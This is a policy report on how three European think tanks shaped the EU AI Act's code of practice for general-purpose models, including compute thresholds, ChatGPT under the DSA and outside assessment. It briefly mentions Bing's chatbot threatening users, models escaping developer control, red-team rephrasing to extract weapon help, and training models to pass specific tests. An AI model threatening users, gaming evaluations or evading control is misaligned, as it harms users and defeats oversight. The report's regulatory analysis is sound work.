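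These positions are those of the European Policy Centre's researchers rather than Pour Demain's. Whatever help Pour Demain gave, the researchers reached their own reading of the code. The brief and the guide both call for more staff, as did many others, but they describe the code differently on two points. Torchio and Goodger wrote that the final text had dropped its protections for whistleblowers, and they wanted them restored. A month earlier, Farrell and Emborg had listed such protections among the duties of signatories. The chairs most likely removed a separate commitment on whistleblowers but kept a shorter duty elsewhere. The brief also criticises the code in one passage for requiring documents only after a model's release, whereas the guide says that a provider must submit its safety report beforehand.

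Farrell's seat in the OECD's expert group on AI incidents is a more lasting connection. The group's work is closely related to the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Governments can compare such reports only if they agree on what counts as an incident, and members of the group can take part in that discussion outside the EU's procedures. The break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents that followed have made the question more pressing. The seat gave Farrell access to the discussion, but what he proposed there and whether the group adopted any of it are unconfirmed.

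Pour Demain's priorities may now be changing under new leadership. In the spring of 2026, Abra Ganz was introduced as the group's incoming director of AI policy (Harvard University, *Abra Ganz*), and she has since been listed as its head of AI policy (Tech Policy Press, *Abra Ganz*). It is unconfirmed whether she replaced Marti. She researches how people oversee AI use, including by armed forces, and was due to speak at Harvard in April 2026 on oversight in the US Department of Defense. The AI Act excludes military uses, so if Pour Demain took up that part of her work, it would need an audience beyond the AI Office. She writes for Tech Policy Press in a personal capacity, so her articles there don't commit the group to any position.

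## What has interface argued about regulating general-purpose AI?

interface has examined the rules for general-purpose models more closely than the Centre for Future Generations has, and it is more critical of them than Pour Demain's guide. Its most important texts on the subject are a map of AI risks, which it published under its old name in July 2023, and an analysis of the finished code from July 2025.

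### The 2023 risk map

*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) groups nine risks for policymakers to consider into three classes: unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. When it was published, the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's first draft had dealt with AI systems built for a particular purpose, but by June 2023 both the member states and the European Parliament wanted direct rules for general-purpose models.

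Unreliability covers unintended harm. Developers can't fully explain or predict what a general-purpose model will do, and they can't test it on every possible input. In one experiment, only 7% of the pictures of doctors generated by Stable Diffusion showed women, although 39% of American doctors are women. A New York lawyer relied on false legal research from ChatGPT.

Misuse covers intentional harm. A criminal could use a model to write convincing phishing emails or help program malware. He wouldn't need to build the model, because he could download an open one, bypass the safeguards of a commercial one or use a stolen copy.

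The systemic class covers the risks of a whole society depending on a few models. The companies that control access to those models could gain a great deal of economic power, even if every model worked perfectly and nobody misused it.

The classes are useful because they call for different remedies. For example, better testing may make a model more reliable, but a more reliable model is also more useful to criminals. Maham and Küspert acknowledged that the classes overlap, since an unreliable model can make disinformation easier to spread.

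They also argued that rules for the makers of finished products would not be enough, because a company that builds on someone else's model inherits its faults and usually can't fix them. They expected the AI Act to be only part of the answer, and suggested that governments might also need education programmes, redistribution, funding for safety research and international agreements.

Most of their examples are single incidents or small experiments, which show that a harm can happen but not how often it does. They had especially little evidence about accidents, because general-purpose models were not yet running critical systems. They extrapolated from cases such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users, and warned that the danger would grow as models acted more autonomously and with less supervision. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this warning.

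The map's list of nine risks has at least one gap: it omits environmental harm, although Maham and Küspert quoted an amendment from the Parliament that mentioned the environment. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of the academic literature, includes environmental harm.

#### What reached the AI Act

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act describes the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose. Recitals explain a law and have no binding force of their own, but this one is the best part of the Act to compare with the map.

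| Class on the map | Risk | Place in recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Discrimination and stereotypes | Named |
| Unreliability | Misinformation and privacy violations | Named |
| Unreliability | Accidents | Named, along with disruption of critical sectors |
| Misuse | Cybercrime | Named, as offensive cyber capabilities |
| Misuse | Biological threats | Named |
| Misuse | Politically motivated misuse | Partly: harm to democratic processes, but not surveillance |
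| Systemic | Concentrated economic power and inequality | Absent |
| Systemic | Ideological uniformity, when one developer's values spread through a widely used model | Absent |
| Systemic | Change too fast for society to adapt, for example in jobs and schools | Absent, apart from a general mention of public health |

The Act therefore uses "systemic risk" mostly for what Maham and Küspert called unreliability and misuse, and omits most of what they called systemic. The recital's list is open-ended, and the Act's definition includes harm to society as a whole, so the AI Office could still argue that concentrated economic power is a systemic risk. But it is more likely to focus on the Commission's main examples, such as biological incidents and loss of control, which don't include discrimination either.

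The systemic class has had more success in research. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a journal article, cites the map when it describes the centralisation of power, social disruption and ideological uniformity. The first International AI Safety Report, whose chair Yoshua Bengio also led a working group on the code, similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to GRIP's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The division is fairly obvious, so the resemblance doesn't show that it came from interface.

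### How the code differs from voluntary commitments

A week after the experts delivered the code, interface published *From Code to Compliance*, by Lisa Soder, then its acting head of technical AI governance, and Ema Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office. Soder and Prović (2025) argued that companies and governments had already agreed to most of the code's principles elsewhere, including that developers should manage risks, test their models, protect them from theft and accept outside scrutiny. The copyright chapter was the main exception, because it reflects EU law.

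At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to test models before release and to stop development if they couldn't make a model safe. The G7 countries had their own code of conduct, the Hiroshima Process. Soder and Prović saw three differences between such commitments and the EU code.

The EU code is more specific than the Seoul commitments, which called for each company to have a plan to manage risks. The code sets out which risks the plan must address, when the company must test for them and how it must document the results. However, it is much stricter about procedure than about how safe a model has to be. Soder and Prović noted that it requires state-of-the-art safeguards without listing them. A company also writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk.

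The code is also backed by the AI Act. A company that breaks the Act risks a fine or, in extreme cases, the removal of its model from the European market, rather than just the bad publicity it would risk by breaking a voluntary promise. Soder and Prović contrasted this with the UK, whose AI Security Institute works with developers as a technical partner and can't force them to do anything.

The last difference is how experts wrote the code. Standards bodies usually allow little public input, and some charge fees that small organisations can't afford. For the code, independent chairs weighed comments from about 1,000 participants. Soder and Prović thought this could produce rules that people trust more. They cited surveys in which 82% of American voters doubted that technology executives could regulate themselves and 63% doubted that regulators understood the technology.

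This is the weakest part of their argument, because American opinion about regulators is weak evidence of whether Europeans trust a drafting process that most of them have never heard of. Soder and Prović conceded that such participation can be merely symbolic, but they did not discuss the extra workshops that model providers had with the chairs. Prović also worked for the office that organised the process. interface disclosed this, and added that the views were the authors' own and that the Commission may review its staff's publications for accuracy and sensitive information. The brief is well informed, but its praise of the process comes partly from an insider.

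Soder and Prović's reading of the code on safety reports and whistleblowers is closer to Torchio and Goodger's than to Farrell and Emborg's. They wrote that providers can send the AI Office their safety reports when they release a model or shortly afterwards, and that the final text only refers to the existing EU directive on whistleblowers. That directive probably wouldn't protect employees in the United States, where many of the leading developers are.

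Soder and Prović hoped the code would produce the first detailed record of how leading AI companies manage risk. Regulators could use it to find out which risk assessments predicted real problems and which safeguards worked. But companies send much of this material to the AI Office in confidence, so other governments and researchers will learn from it only if the Office or the companies share it.

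### What the code needs to succeed

Soder and Prović argued that the code could still fail after a good start. They said it would need expert staff at the AI Office, political will and regular updating.

The AI Office needs people who can question the technical claims of very rich companies. Soder and Prović recommended following the UK's institute, which hired experts directly from AI companies and leading research institutions. The Office's safety staff is still small for supervising developers whose models change every few months.

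The Commission also has to resist pressure from the US government and from companies that threaten to delay products in Europe. Soder and Prović were encouraged that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had reportedly refused to bargain over EU digital law in trade talks. The Commission has since demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, but doing so carries little political risk. A fine or an order to withdraw an American model would test its resolve much more.

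Finally, Soder and Prović wanted the Office to revise the code's technical provisions on a regular and predictable schedule so that they wouldn't become obsolete. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, meets a small part of this request. It deals with the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power.

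The report compares these duties with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a checklist. This should make the commitment easier to follow, but the report interprets the existing wording without updating it. The Commission published such guidance more than 15 months after the code came out, which also suggests that the text was less clear than Soder and Prović thought when they called it "more or less a manual for compliance".

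### Does the compute threshold catch too many models?

interface's most specific criticism concerns the threshold of 10^25 operations. According to Soder and Prović, the drafters wanted the safety and security chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. By their count, which links to data from the research group Epoch AI, about 33 models were already above the line in July 2025. They called this a "notable discrepancy" between the intended and actual scope.

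However, this comparison doesn't show that the threshold caught more companies than the drafters wanted, because one figure counts models and the other counts the companies that provide them. A provider can have several models on the market at once. If 11 providers each had three models above the threshold, there would be 33 models, but the number of providers would still be within the drafters' range. Farrell and Emborg reported an estimate of 11 providers the following month.

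Later in the same brief, Soder and Prović wrote that the drafters had intended the strictest rules for "only a handful of frontier models". That would clearly make 33 too many, but it is a different aim from covering 5 to 15 providers, and they didn't explain the change.

The number of providers determines how many companies the AI Office has to deal with and how many must write a safety framework, while the number of models determines how many evaluations and reports there are. A company with six models above the threshold has much more to do than a company with one, though it can reuse some of the work for similar models.

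The number of models above the threshold in December 2026 is unconfirmed but almost certainly higher than 33, and the number of providers may have passed 15. The criticism could therefore be correct now, even though the figures didn't support it in 2025.

Compute is a crude measure, as Soder and Prović wrote, but its great advantage is that a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. Maham and Küspert had given the reasoning for such a measure two years earlier: larger models need more compute and tend to be more capable, so they carry more risk. In a footnote, they added that better data, designs and algorithms also make models more capable.

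These other improvements mean that the threshold can also miss dangerous models, a problem that Soder and Prović didn't discuss. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. After two years, a developer could match a model that took 10^25 operations using 2.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Act partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

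Soder and Prović noted that the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that supplements or amends details of a law, but they didn't propose a new figure. The right figure depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to supervise the leading companies, the threshold has to rise as they use more compute. But raising it is dangerous if the aim is to supervise every model that could cause a disaster, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better one appears.

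The Act leans towards the first aim, since a provider can avoid the extra duties by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. That gives Soder and Prović's criticism some legal support. It is also a reason to exempt older models one at a time before raising the threshold for everyone.

### ChatGPT under two EU laws

On 1 October 2026 interface published *Different Risks, Different Rules?*, a brief on ChatGPT under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The brief's arguments and recommendations are unconfirmed, but other writers have described the legal problem it addresses.

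The Digital Services Act places extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search feature in October 2025, according to Jahangir's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (2025). On 31 August 2026 the EU made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot subject to these duties. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI had four months to comply. The company must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to users' well-being or public security.

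The Digital Services Act regulates the service that people use, in this case ChatGPT, while the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models regulate the model behind it. If another company builds a product on the same model, the AI Act's duties still apply to OpenAI as the model's provider, but ChatGPT's designation doesn't cover that product.

*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explained that the EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine covers the part that retrieves information but not the part that converses. Classing it as a platform would have given OpenAI protection from liability, because platforms are generally not liable for illegal material from their users until they know about it. That protection fits a chatbot badly, since the chatbot writes the answers itself.

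Vermeulen and Lemoine also distinguish between ChatGPT's search and chat functions in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Users may not notice when one answer comes from the web and the next from the model's training. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had treated ChatGPT as a hybrid of the two kinds of service.

For some typical risks, the division between the laws looks roughly like this:

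| Risk | Digital Services Act | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's search directs users to illegal content | Covered | Named in recital 110, but not a main focus |
| Search answers mislead large numbers of voters | Covered | Covered if it amounts to large-scale manipulation |
| The model helps someone plan a biological attack | Partly at most | Covered |
| The model escapes its developer's control | Not covered | Covered |
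| Users become emotionally dependent on the chatbot | Unclear | Unclear |

Emotional dependence is the most obvious gap. It usually develops in ordinary conversation, outside the search function, and it isn't among the Commission's main examples of systemic risk under the AI Act. The Office could treat it as a threat to public health if it affected enough people, but the two laws currently leave it unclear whether companies have to assess the risk.

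The AI Act tries to prevent duplicate work where it overlaps with the Digital Services Act. CMPF, a media research centre at the European University Institute, points to recital 118. When a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model, the EU assumes that risk management under the Digital Services Act also satisfies the AI Act, unless the model poses other risks. This probably won't save much work for the most capable models, because those other risks include biological attacks and loss of control.

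One assessment may not satisfy both laws, even where they cover the same subjects. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* summarises a study which found that the two sets of duties cover similar subjects but follow different methods. Under the Digital Services Act, a company has to consider how its service spreads illegal content and disinformation, including through the algorithms that select what people see. A laboratory test of a model's capabilities won't show how the service spreads such material.

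*AI Act and DSA* argues that unclear wording in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act forces companies into exhaustive and expensive reviews, which are especially hard on small and medium-sized businesses. It calls for clearer risk categories and simpler compliance. The point about clarity is fair, but small businesses seldom face both sets of duties. One applies only to services with tens of millions of users, and the other only to the most capable models. The paper also acknowledges that the Digital Services Act doesn't fully deal with misaligned models or dangerous capabilities, so repealing one set of duties would leave gaps.

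The legal scholar Joan Barata raised a narrower objection before the designation. As Jahangir reported, he pointed out that only some of ChatGPT's features are search, and that the two laws overlap on systemic risk. The Commission enforces both laws against OpenAI, so it could reduce the duplication by publishing joint guidance. It could also state which law, if either, covers emotional dependence.

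### Start-ups, skills and AI literacy

interface has also questioned how much attention Europe should give to the most capable models. interface's *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models* uses data on 24,468 AI start-ups in the EU, Switzerland, the UK and the US, founded between 2012 and 2025. It examines five markets in which European start-ups are active: business software, healthcare, manufacturing, finance and research tools. interface argues that companies will also create considerable value by applying AI in such markets, whoever builds the leading models.

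This emphasis differs from that of the Centre for Future Generations, which wanted Europe to spend tens of billions on a European laboratory. Both could be right, since a country can profit from AI applications and still be vulnerable if foreign companies withdraw the underlying models. interface's approach is cheaper, but it depends on European companies keeping access to those models. It also makes the AI Act's documentation duties more important economically, because start-ups need to know a model's limits before they build a product on it.

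Much of interface's other AI work concerns people's skills. Pal and Schneider (2026), in *Germany's AI Divide*, analysed about 117,000 professional profiles and found that Berlin has the most AI specialists relative to its population, with established industry and start-ups competing for them. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, address the AI Act's duty on organisations to help their staff understand AI. The Act previously required measures to ensure a "sufficient" level of this knowledge, but since July 2026 organisations have instead had to "support the development" of it. The researchers propose basic awareness for all staff, training on specific systems for staff who use AI in their jobs, and a documented assessment for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems. interface advises against an official certificate for now,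 because the existing tests were designed for students and the general public, and a certificate without a reliable test could become a box-ticking exercise.

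## What part did they play in the AI Act consultations and the code of practice?

interface and Pour Demain both commented publicly on the code of practice while the chairs were drafting it. The Centre for Future Generations is not known to have done so. Beyond that, little is on record about what the three groups did in the EU's formal procedures. In the table below, "documented" means that a public text confirms the activity, "own account" means that only the group and its allies describe it, and "unknown" means that the group may have done it but nothing confirms it.

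| | Centre for Future Generations | Pour Demain | interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to Commission consultations | Documented: one, on AI in science. On the AI Act: unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Seat in a working group | Unknown | Own account: took part in the code process. Working group: unknown | Unknown |
| Public comments on a draft of the code | Unknown | Documented: joint letter on the third draft | Documented: position statement during the last comment round |
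| Written submissions to the chairs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meetings in EU registers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Entry on AI in the German lobby register | Unknown | Unknown | Documented: June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Position on the Digital Omnibus | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The gaps matter most for the working groups, because any of the three organisations could have had a representative in all four groups and sent the chairs detailed comments on every draft without publishing them. Anyone doing so had to work quickly. The European Commission scheduled the meetings on the second draft for the week of 13 January 2025, and written comments were due on Wednesday 15 January.

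EU registers would fill only part of the gap. They cover contacts with politicians and officials, but independent experts wrote the code. If a think tank had a long discussion with one of the chairs, it would probably not appear in any register.

### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations hired its first staff in 2022, too late for the consultation that followed the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In its one confirmed reply to a Commission consultation, in 2025, it asked for a central European laboratory as part of the strategy for AI in science, a subject that has little to do with the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models.

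The centre had a team working on advanced AI throughout the drafting of the code, so its apparent absence was probably a choice to prioritise other work, unless it took part without publicising it.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has since shown more interest in how governments check compliance. In a submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, it proposed that other countries adopt the method behind its Enforcement Tracker and asked for an intergovernmental expert group on common methods for auditing AI. Because the submission was written for the UN, it doesn't show what CFG wanted from the EU code.

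One of the 20 policies in the centre's April 2026 list is to simplify EU digital law while keeping its protections. This is the closest thing to a position on the Digital Omnibus, but it is compatible with either supporting or opposing most of the amendments.

### Pour Demain

Pour Demain's clearest intervention was a joint letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in spring 2025. *Civil society's urgent warning*, the copy published by the digital rights organisation CDT, lists 16 signatories, including the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research organisation) and The Future Society (an AI governance nonprofit). Neither interface nor the Centre for Future Generations signed.

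Another signatory's copy, 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), describes the signatories in its title as participants in the code process. They write that they were all "engaged in detailed argument across the Code". This is fairly good evidence that Pour Demain took part, but it doesn't show which working groups it joined or what it asked for there.

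The letter concerned child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent and risks to fundamental rights. In the third draft, the chairs had moved these to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", so a provider could decide whether to assess them. The signatories objected that this would leave the problem to the companies that build products on the models, and would weaken outside assessments because assessors would examine only the risks the provider had selected.

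Supporters of the draft had argued that such risks arise mostly in finished products. The signatories answered that the way a company trains and adjusts a model also affects these risks. They also said that the leading developers' safety policies were a poor basis for the code, since almost none dealt seriously with human rights or child abuse material.

Their legal argument was weaker. They rejected the view that a systemic risk must result from a model's high-impact capabilities, but the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The final safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats this link to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of systemic risk.

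The chairs partly accepted the signatories' main demand. Under the final chapter, a provider has to draw on a list of examples when it identifies the risks its model might pose. The list includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But the only risks that every provider must treat as systemic are the Commission's four main examples, which include loss of control and cyber offence. A provider must therefore consider the risks in the letter, but it can conclude that they aren't systemic for its own model.

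Pour Demain deserves only a small share of the credit for this change, because it was one of 16 signatories and several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act had already sent Virkkunen a similar protest, which became public on 25 March.

### interface

interface openly declares that it tries to influence the law on general-purpose AI. According to Lobbyregister's *EU-Gesetz zur künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in Germany's official lobby register, it seeks European AI legislation with binding rules and effective state oversight for general-purpose AI.

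The register covers lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, not of the Commission. Lobbying in Berlin could have affected the code, because Germany sits on the AI Board, which helped to judge whether the code was adequate. But interface filed the entry on 30 June 2025, three months after the last round of comments closed and ten days before the code came out. The entry gives a general aim and doesn't mention any meeting, official or clause of the code.

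The entry was active until 14 April 2026, about three months before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus. It is not confirmed why the entry ended; interface may have stopped lobbying on the subject or replaced the entry with a new one.

A statement on third-party assessment is the best evidence of what interface wanted from the code. It contains the only demand by any of the three groups that is specific enough to follow from one draft to the next, including the number of weeks.

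### The case for outside assessors

interface published the statement on 20 March 2025, nine days after the third draft appeared and ten days before comments were due. Its authors were Lisa Soder of interface and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called mandatory assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure in the whole drafting process.

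Soder and Oueslati wanted third-party assessment to be the default for models with systemic risk. As they described it, independent assessors review how the provider manages risk and run a series of tests, usually to see whether they can get harmful output from the model. A provider would be exempt only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor.

#### Conflicts of interest

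A company that tests its own model has a financial reason to find it safe. Soder and Oueslati thought this especially dangerous for general-purpose models because testers have much freedom to choose their methods. For example, a model may refuse a single, plainly worded request for help with a weapon but answer after a tester spends three weeks rephrasing it. A company that wants a reassuring result can stop after the first request without falsifying anything.

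They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where internal conflicts of interest had undermined safety or honesty. Boeing fits their argument well, since American regulators had let its own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Enron and Wirecard fit it badly, because outside auditors approved their accounts for years. Those two cases show that an outside assessor is of little use if it depends on the company it assesses.

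The same problem could arise with AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how to assess the leading developers, warns that assessors may avoid findings that would annoy a developer because they need its cooperation to get access to its next model. Soder and Oueslati proposed addressing the problem with an accreditation scheme, in which the AI Office would check that assessors were competent and independent.

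#### Medical devices and boilers

Soder and Oueslati pointed out that EU law already requires independent assessment of many risky products, including some medical devices and machines. They asked why the most capable AI models should be exempt when syringes and boilers are not.

The comparison is persuasive as an argument about priorities, but they overstated it by writing that the EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries. Manufacturers can certify many lower-risk products themselves, and the AI Act lets companies assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment.

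A boiler inspector also has an agreed test, which sets the pressure a boiler must withstand. General-purpose models have no such standard, so an outside assessor has to make many of the same choices as an internal one. Independence removes one source of bias from those choices but doesn't improve the test.

Their comparison with the Digital Services Act is closer. That act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, even though the technology is sensitive and few auditors had experience with such work when the rules began.

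#### Smaller companies

Soder and Oueslati also argued that assessments would help European business. They expected Europe to profit from AI mainly by building it into other products, and most of the companies doing this are small. Unlike a large car manufacturer, which can demand safety certificates from its suppliers, a start-up that uses a model from OpenAI or Google has to accept the terms it is offered. If the developer paid for one independent assessment, thousands of smaller companies wouldn't each have to check the model themselves.

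They expected small model developers to benefit too. A large company can hire its own experts in cybersecurity and disinformation, while a small one has to buy that expertise from outside. A legal requirement would create steady demand for assessors, which would bring more of them into the market and lower prices.

The benefit to companies that use the models is less certain than Soder and Oueslati suggested. To benefit, those companies would have to see the assessment results, but the final chapter requires a provider to publish only a summary of its model report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The assessments also deal with dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, while a start-up that makes accounting software mainly needs to know how often the model makes arithmetic errors.

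### The objections of industry

AI companies and their associations objected mainly that the AI Act didn't require outside assessment, that there were too few assessors, that companies would have to reveal secrets, and that the measure could turn into a system of advance approval.

The strongest objection was legal. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper filed in the German lobby register, argues that the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't prescribe how. It cites recital 114, which mentions both internal and independent external testing. On this reading, a code meant to help companies comply with the Act would impose a duty that the Act's negotiators had left out.

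One answer to this is that the code is voluntary, so a company that objects can decline to sign and show by other means that it complies with the Act. The other is that the Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the chairs could reasonably decide that this includes testing by outsiders. Neither is conclusive, because a company that doesn't sign can expect closer questioning by the AI Office, and experts disagreed about how mature outside testing was.

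The industry paper also said that few experts could assess systemic risks in models and that nobody had reliable criteria for judging whether their tests were valid. It said the code should encourage outside assessment only if the model posed additional risk, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it, and a qualified assessor was available. The leading developers would seldom have lacked that expertise, since they employ many of the world's best specialists.

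The shortage of assessors was a better argument for an exemption than for dropping the requirement. Soder and Oueslati's four-week search was meant to address this shortage. They also thought a voluntary system would prolong it, because few people would start an assessment firm unless they knew companies would need one.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another industry paper in the register, warned after the second draft that mandatory assessments could expose intellectual property and cause bottlenecks. The concern about intellectual property is reasonable, since a thorough assessor may need access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The chairs addressed much of that concern in the third draft by letting providers reject any assessor who refused to protect confidential information.

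Companies could face delays in releasing models if several needed the same few experts at once, but the chairs never gave assessors a veto. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explained that a provider could disagree with an assessor's conclusions as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report. The chairs hoped this would address the fear that outside assessment would amount to advance approval.

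Despite these explanations, industry bodies still called the external risk assessments "burdensome" after the third draft came out, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act’s new GPAI Code out finally*.

### How the wording changed

The requirement changed considerably between December 2024 and July 2025.

| | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final chapter (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
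| What outsiders do | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | Risk assessments, including tests of the model | Tests of the model |
| What they must cover | Only risks where the provider can't show that its model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise or information to assess it | All systemic risks that the provider has identified | The systemic risks under assessment |
| When | Before release | Before release, from 2 November 2025 | During the full risk assessment, with no later starting date |
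| Exemption for safer models | Provider has enough evidence that the model adds no risk to that from models already on the EU market | Model is safely derived from another, or at least as safe as a comparable one | Model is about as safe as a comparable one, or safer |
| Search for an assessor | "Good faith" effort of no set length | Best efforts, for example a public call of at least two weeks | Early search, for example a public call of 20 business days |
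| If the search fails | Provider relies on its own assessment and explains why | Provider takes the added risk and uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable | Provider takes the added uncertainty into account in the same decision |

The largest change came between the second draft, in December, and the third, in March. The third draft extended the requirement for outside assessors from certain risks to every systemic risk a provider had identified, unless the model qualified for an exemption.

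The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made outside assessment the default nine days before Soder and Oueslati called for it. In practice, they were defending the new rule against companies that wanted to remove it. The most specific change they requested was to double the search from two weeks to four.

#### Where the final text matches the demand

The final chapter's twenty business days equal the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had asked for. However, the chapter gives the figure only as an example of a proper search, as the third draft did with its two-week call. A provider that had advertised for three weeks and contacted every known assessor directly could argue that it had done enough.

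The chairs also dropped the November 2025 start date, which they had added to the third draft to give companies time to find assessors. A provider that searches for an assessor and can't find one can still use an exemption.

The final chapter makes outside tests more meaningful by requiring providers to give evaluators enough information, computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission, which prevents them from training the model to pass those particular tests.

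Evaluators must also be independent, which the chapter defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. A strict reading would exclude a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer, but the chapter doesn't explain how the definition applies to such firms.

#### Where it falls short

Soder and Oueslati wanted outsiders to review a provider's risk management as well as test its model. The code's third draft required outside risk assessments that included model tests. The final version requires only the tests. An evaluator can therefore report that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but the provider doesn't have to let an outsider judge whether its plan for handling that danger is adequate.

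The final chapter also has an exemption that Soder and Oueslati did not include in their proposal. A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Under the third draft, a model met this standard only if its benchmark scores were all equal to or lower than the reference model's and it had no additional capabilities. The final chapter allows a negligible margin of error and lets the provider disregard minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk.

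Under the third draft, a company that updated a model would have lost the exemption if the new version scored slightly higher on, for example, questions about biology. Under the final text, the company can keep the exemption if it concludes that the risk is materially the same. It has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but it makes the judgement itself, which brings back the conflict of interest that Soder and Oueslati wanted to remove.

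A company probably can't keep avoiding outside tests through a long series of small updates. The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. As models improve, fewer new ones will be comparable to those older models.

The accreditation scheme is also missing. The second and third drafts allowed providers to use assessors recognised by the AI Office but didn't require recognition. The final requirement lists the qualifications an evaluator needs and doesn't mention recognition. Providers choose the evaluator, which makes it easier for them to pick a friendly one.

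### Who else asked for outside assessment

The match between the four-week search and the 20 business days doesn't prove that interface persuaded the chairs. The general idea of external testing was not interface's alone. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that it was already in the first draft, published in November 2024, four months before the statement.

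In the second draft, the chairs wrote that some participants had asked for stricter requirements than those in the first draft, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. They identified model providers as the main critics of strict requirements, but didn't name the participants who wanted stricter ones. interface may have been among them, but dozens of other participants may have been too.

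At least one larger organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, publicly took the same side. It welcomed the third draft's changes because they made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from independent assessment. It compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators check once rather than separately in every car. Soder and Oueslati similarly argued that assessing a model once would spare thousands of smaller companies the work.

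Even if the statement did influence the chairs, interface would have to share the credit with The Future Society, where Oueslati worked. The Future Society and Pour Demain also both signed the letter on fundamental rights, whose signatories complained that providers could narrow the scope of outside assessments. Similar comments from the three groups may therefore not have been independent.

The four-week search is better evidence than the default, because it is an unusual detail and appeared in the code after interface had asked for it. But the chairs may have chosen four weeks for consistency, since elsewhere in the final chapter they give 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Other participants could also have asked for more than two weeks, which is a short time to find a specialist in biological weapons who is free to test a model.

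The number of comments makes it hard to identify any single source. According to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs received 354 responses to the survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. The AI Office later put the total at more than 1,600 over three rounds. If these were all survey responses, the third draft drew more than 900, but the total may include other kinds of feedback.

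With so many comments, many participants could find some of their own suggestions in the final code. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, took part in all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts. Its statement *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* says that the final code reflects most of the nonprofit's recommendations. That is a fuller record of participation than any of the three think tanks has published, but it doesn't show that the chairs made the changes because Partnership on AI had asked for them.

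The chairs could also have reached interface's conclusion independently, since they were specialists who knew the arguments for outside testing before the drafting began. Crediting interface with the longer search would require its written comments, those of other participants, and some record of why the chairs chose the figure.

### The complaint about privileged access

On 30 June 2025, ten days before the code came out, Oueslati and Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director who had retired that year, made a more serious accusation. They wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) that the Commission had held separate meetings with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

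By then, the last public draft was more than three months old. If the accusation was correct, the companies could object to specific sentences while the other participants didn't know what the chairs had changed since March. A small think tank would have been especially disadvantaged, because even its well-argued comments would have been of little use if they addressed clauses that had since been removed.

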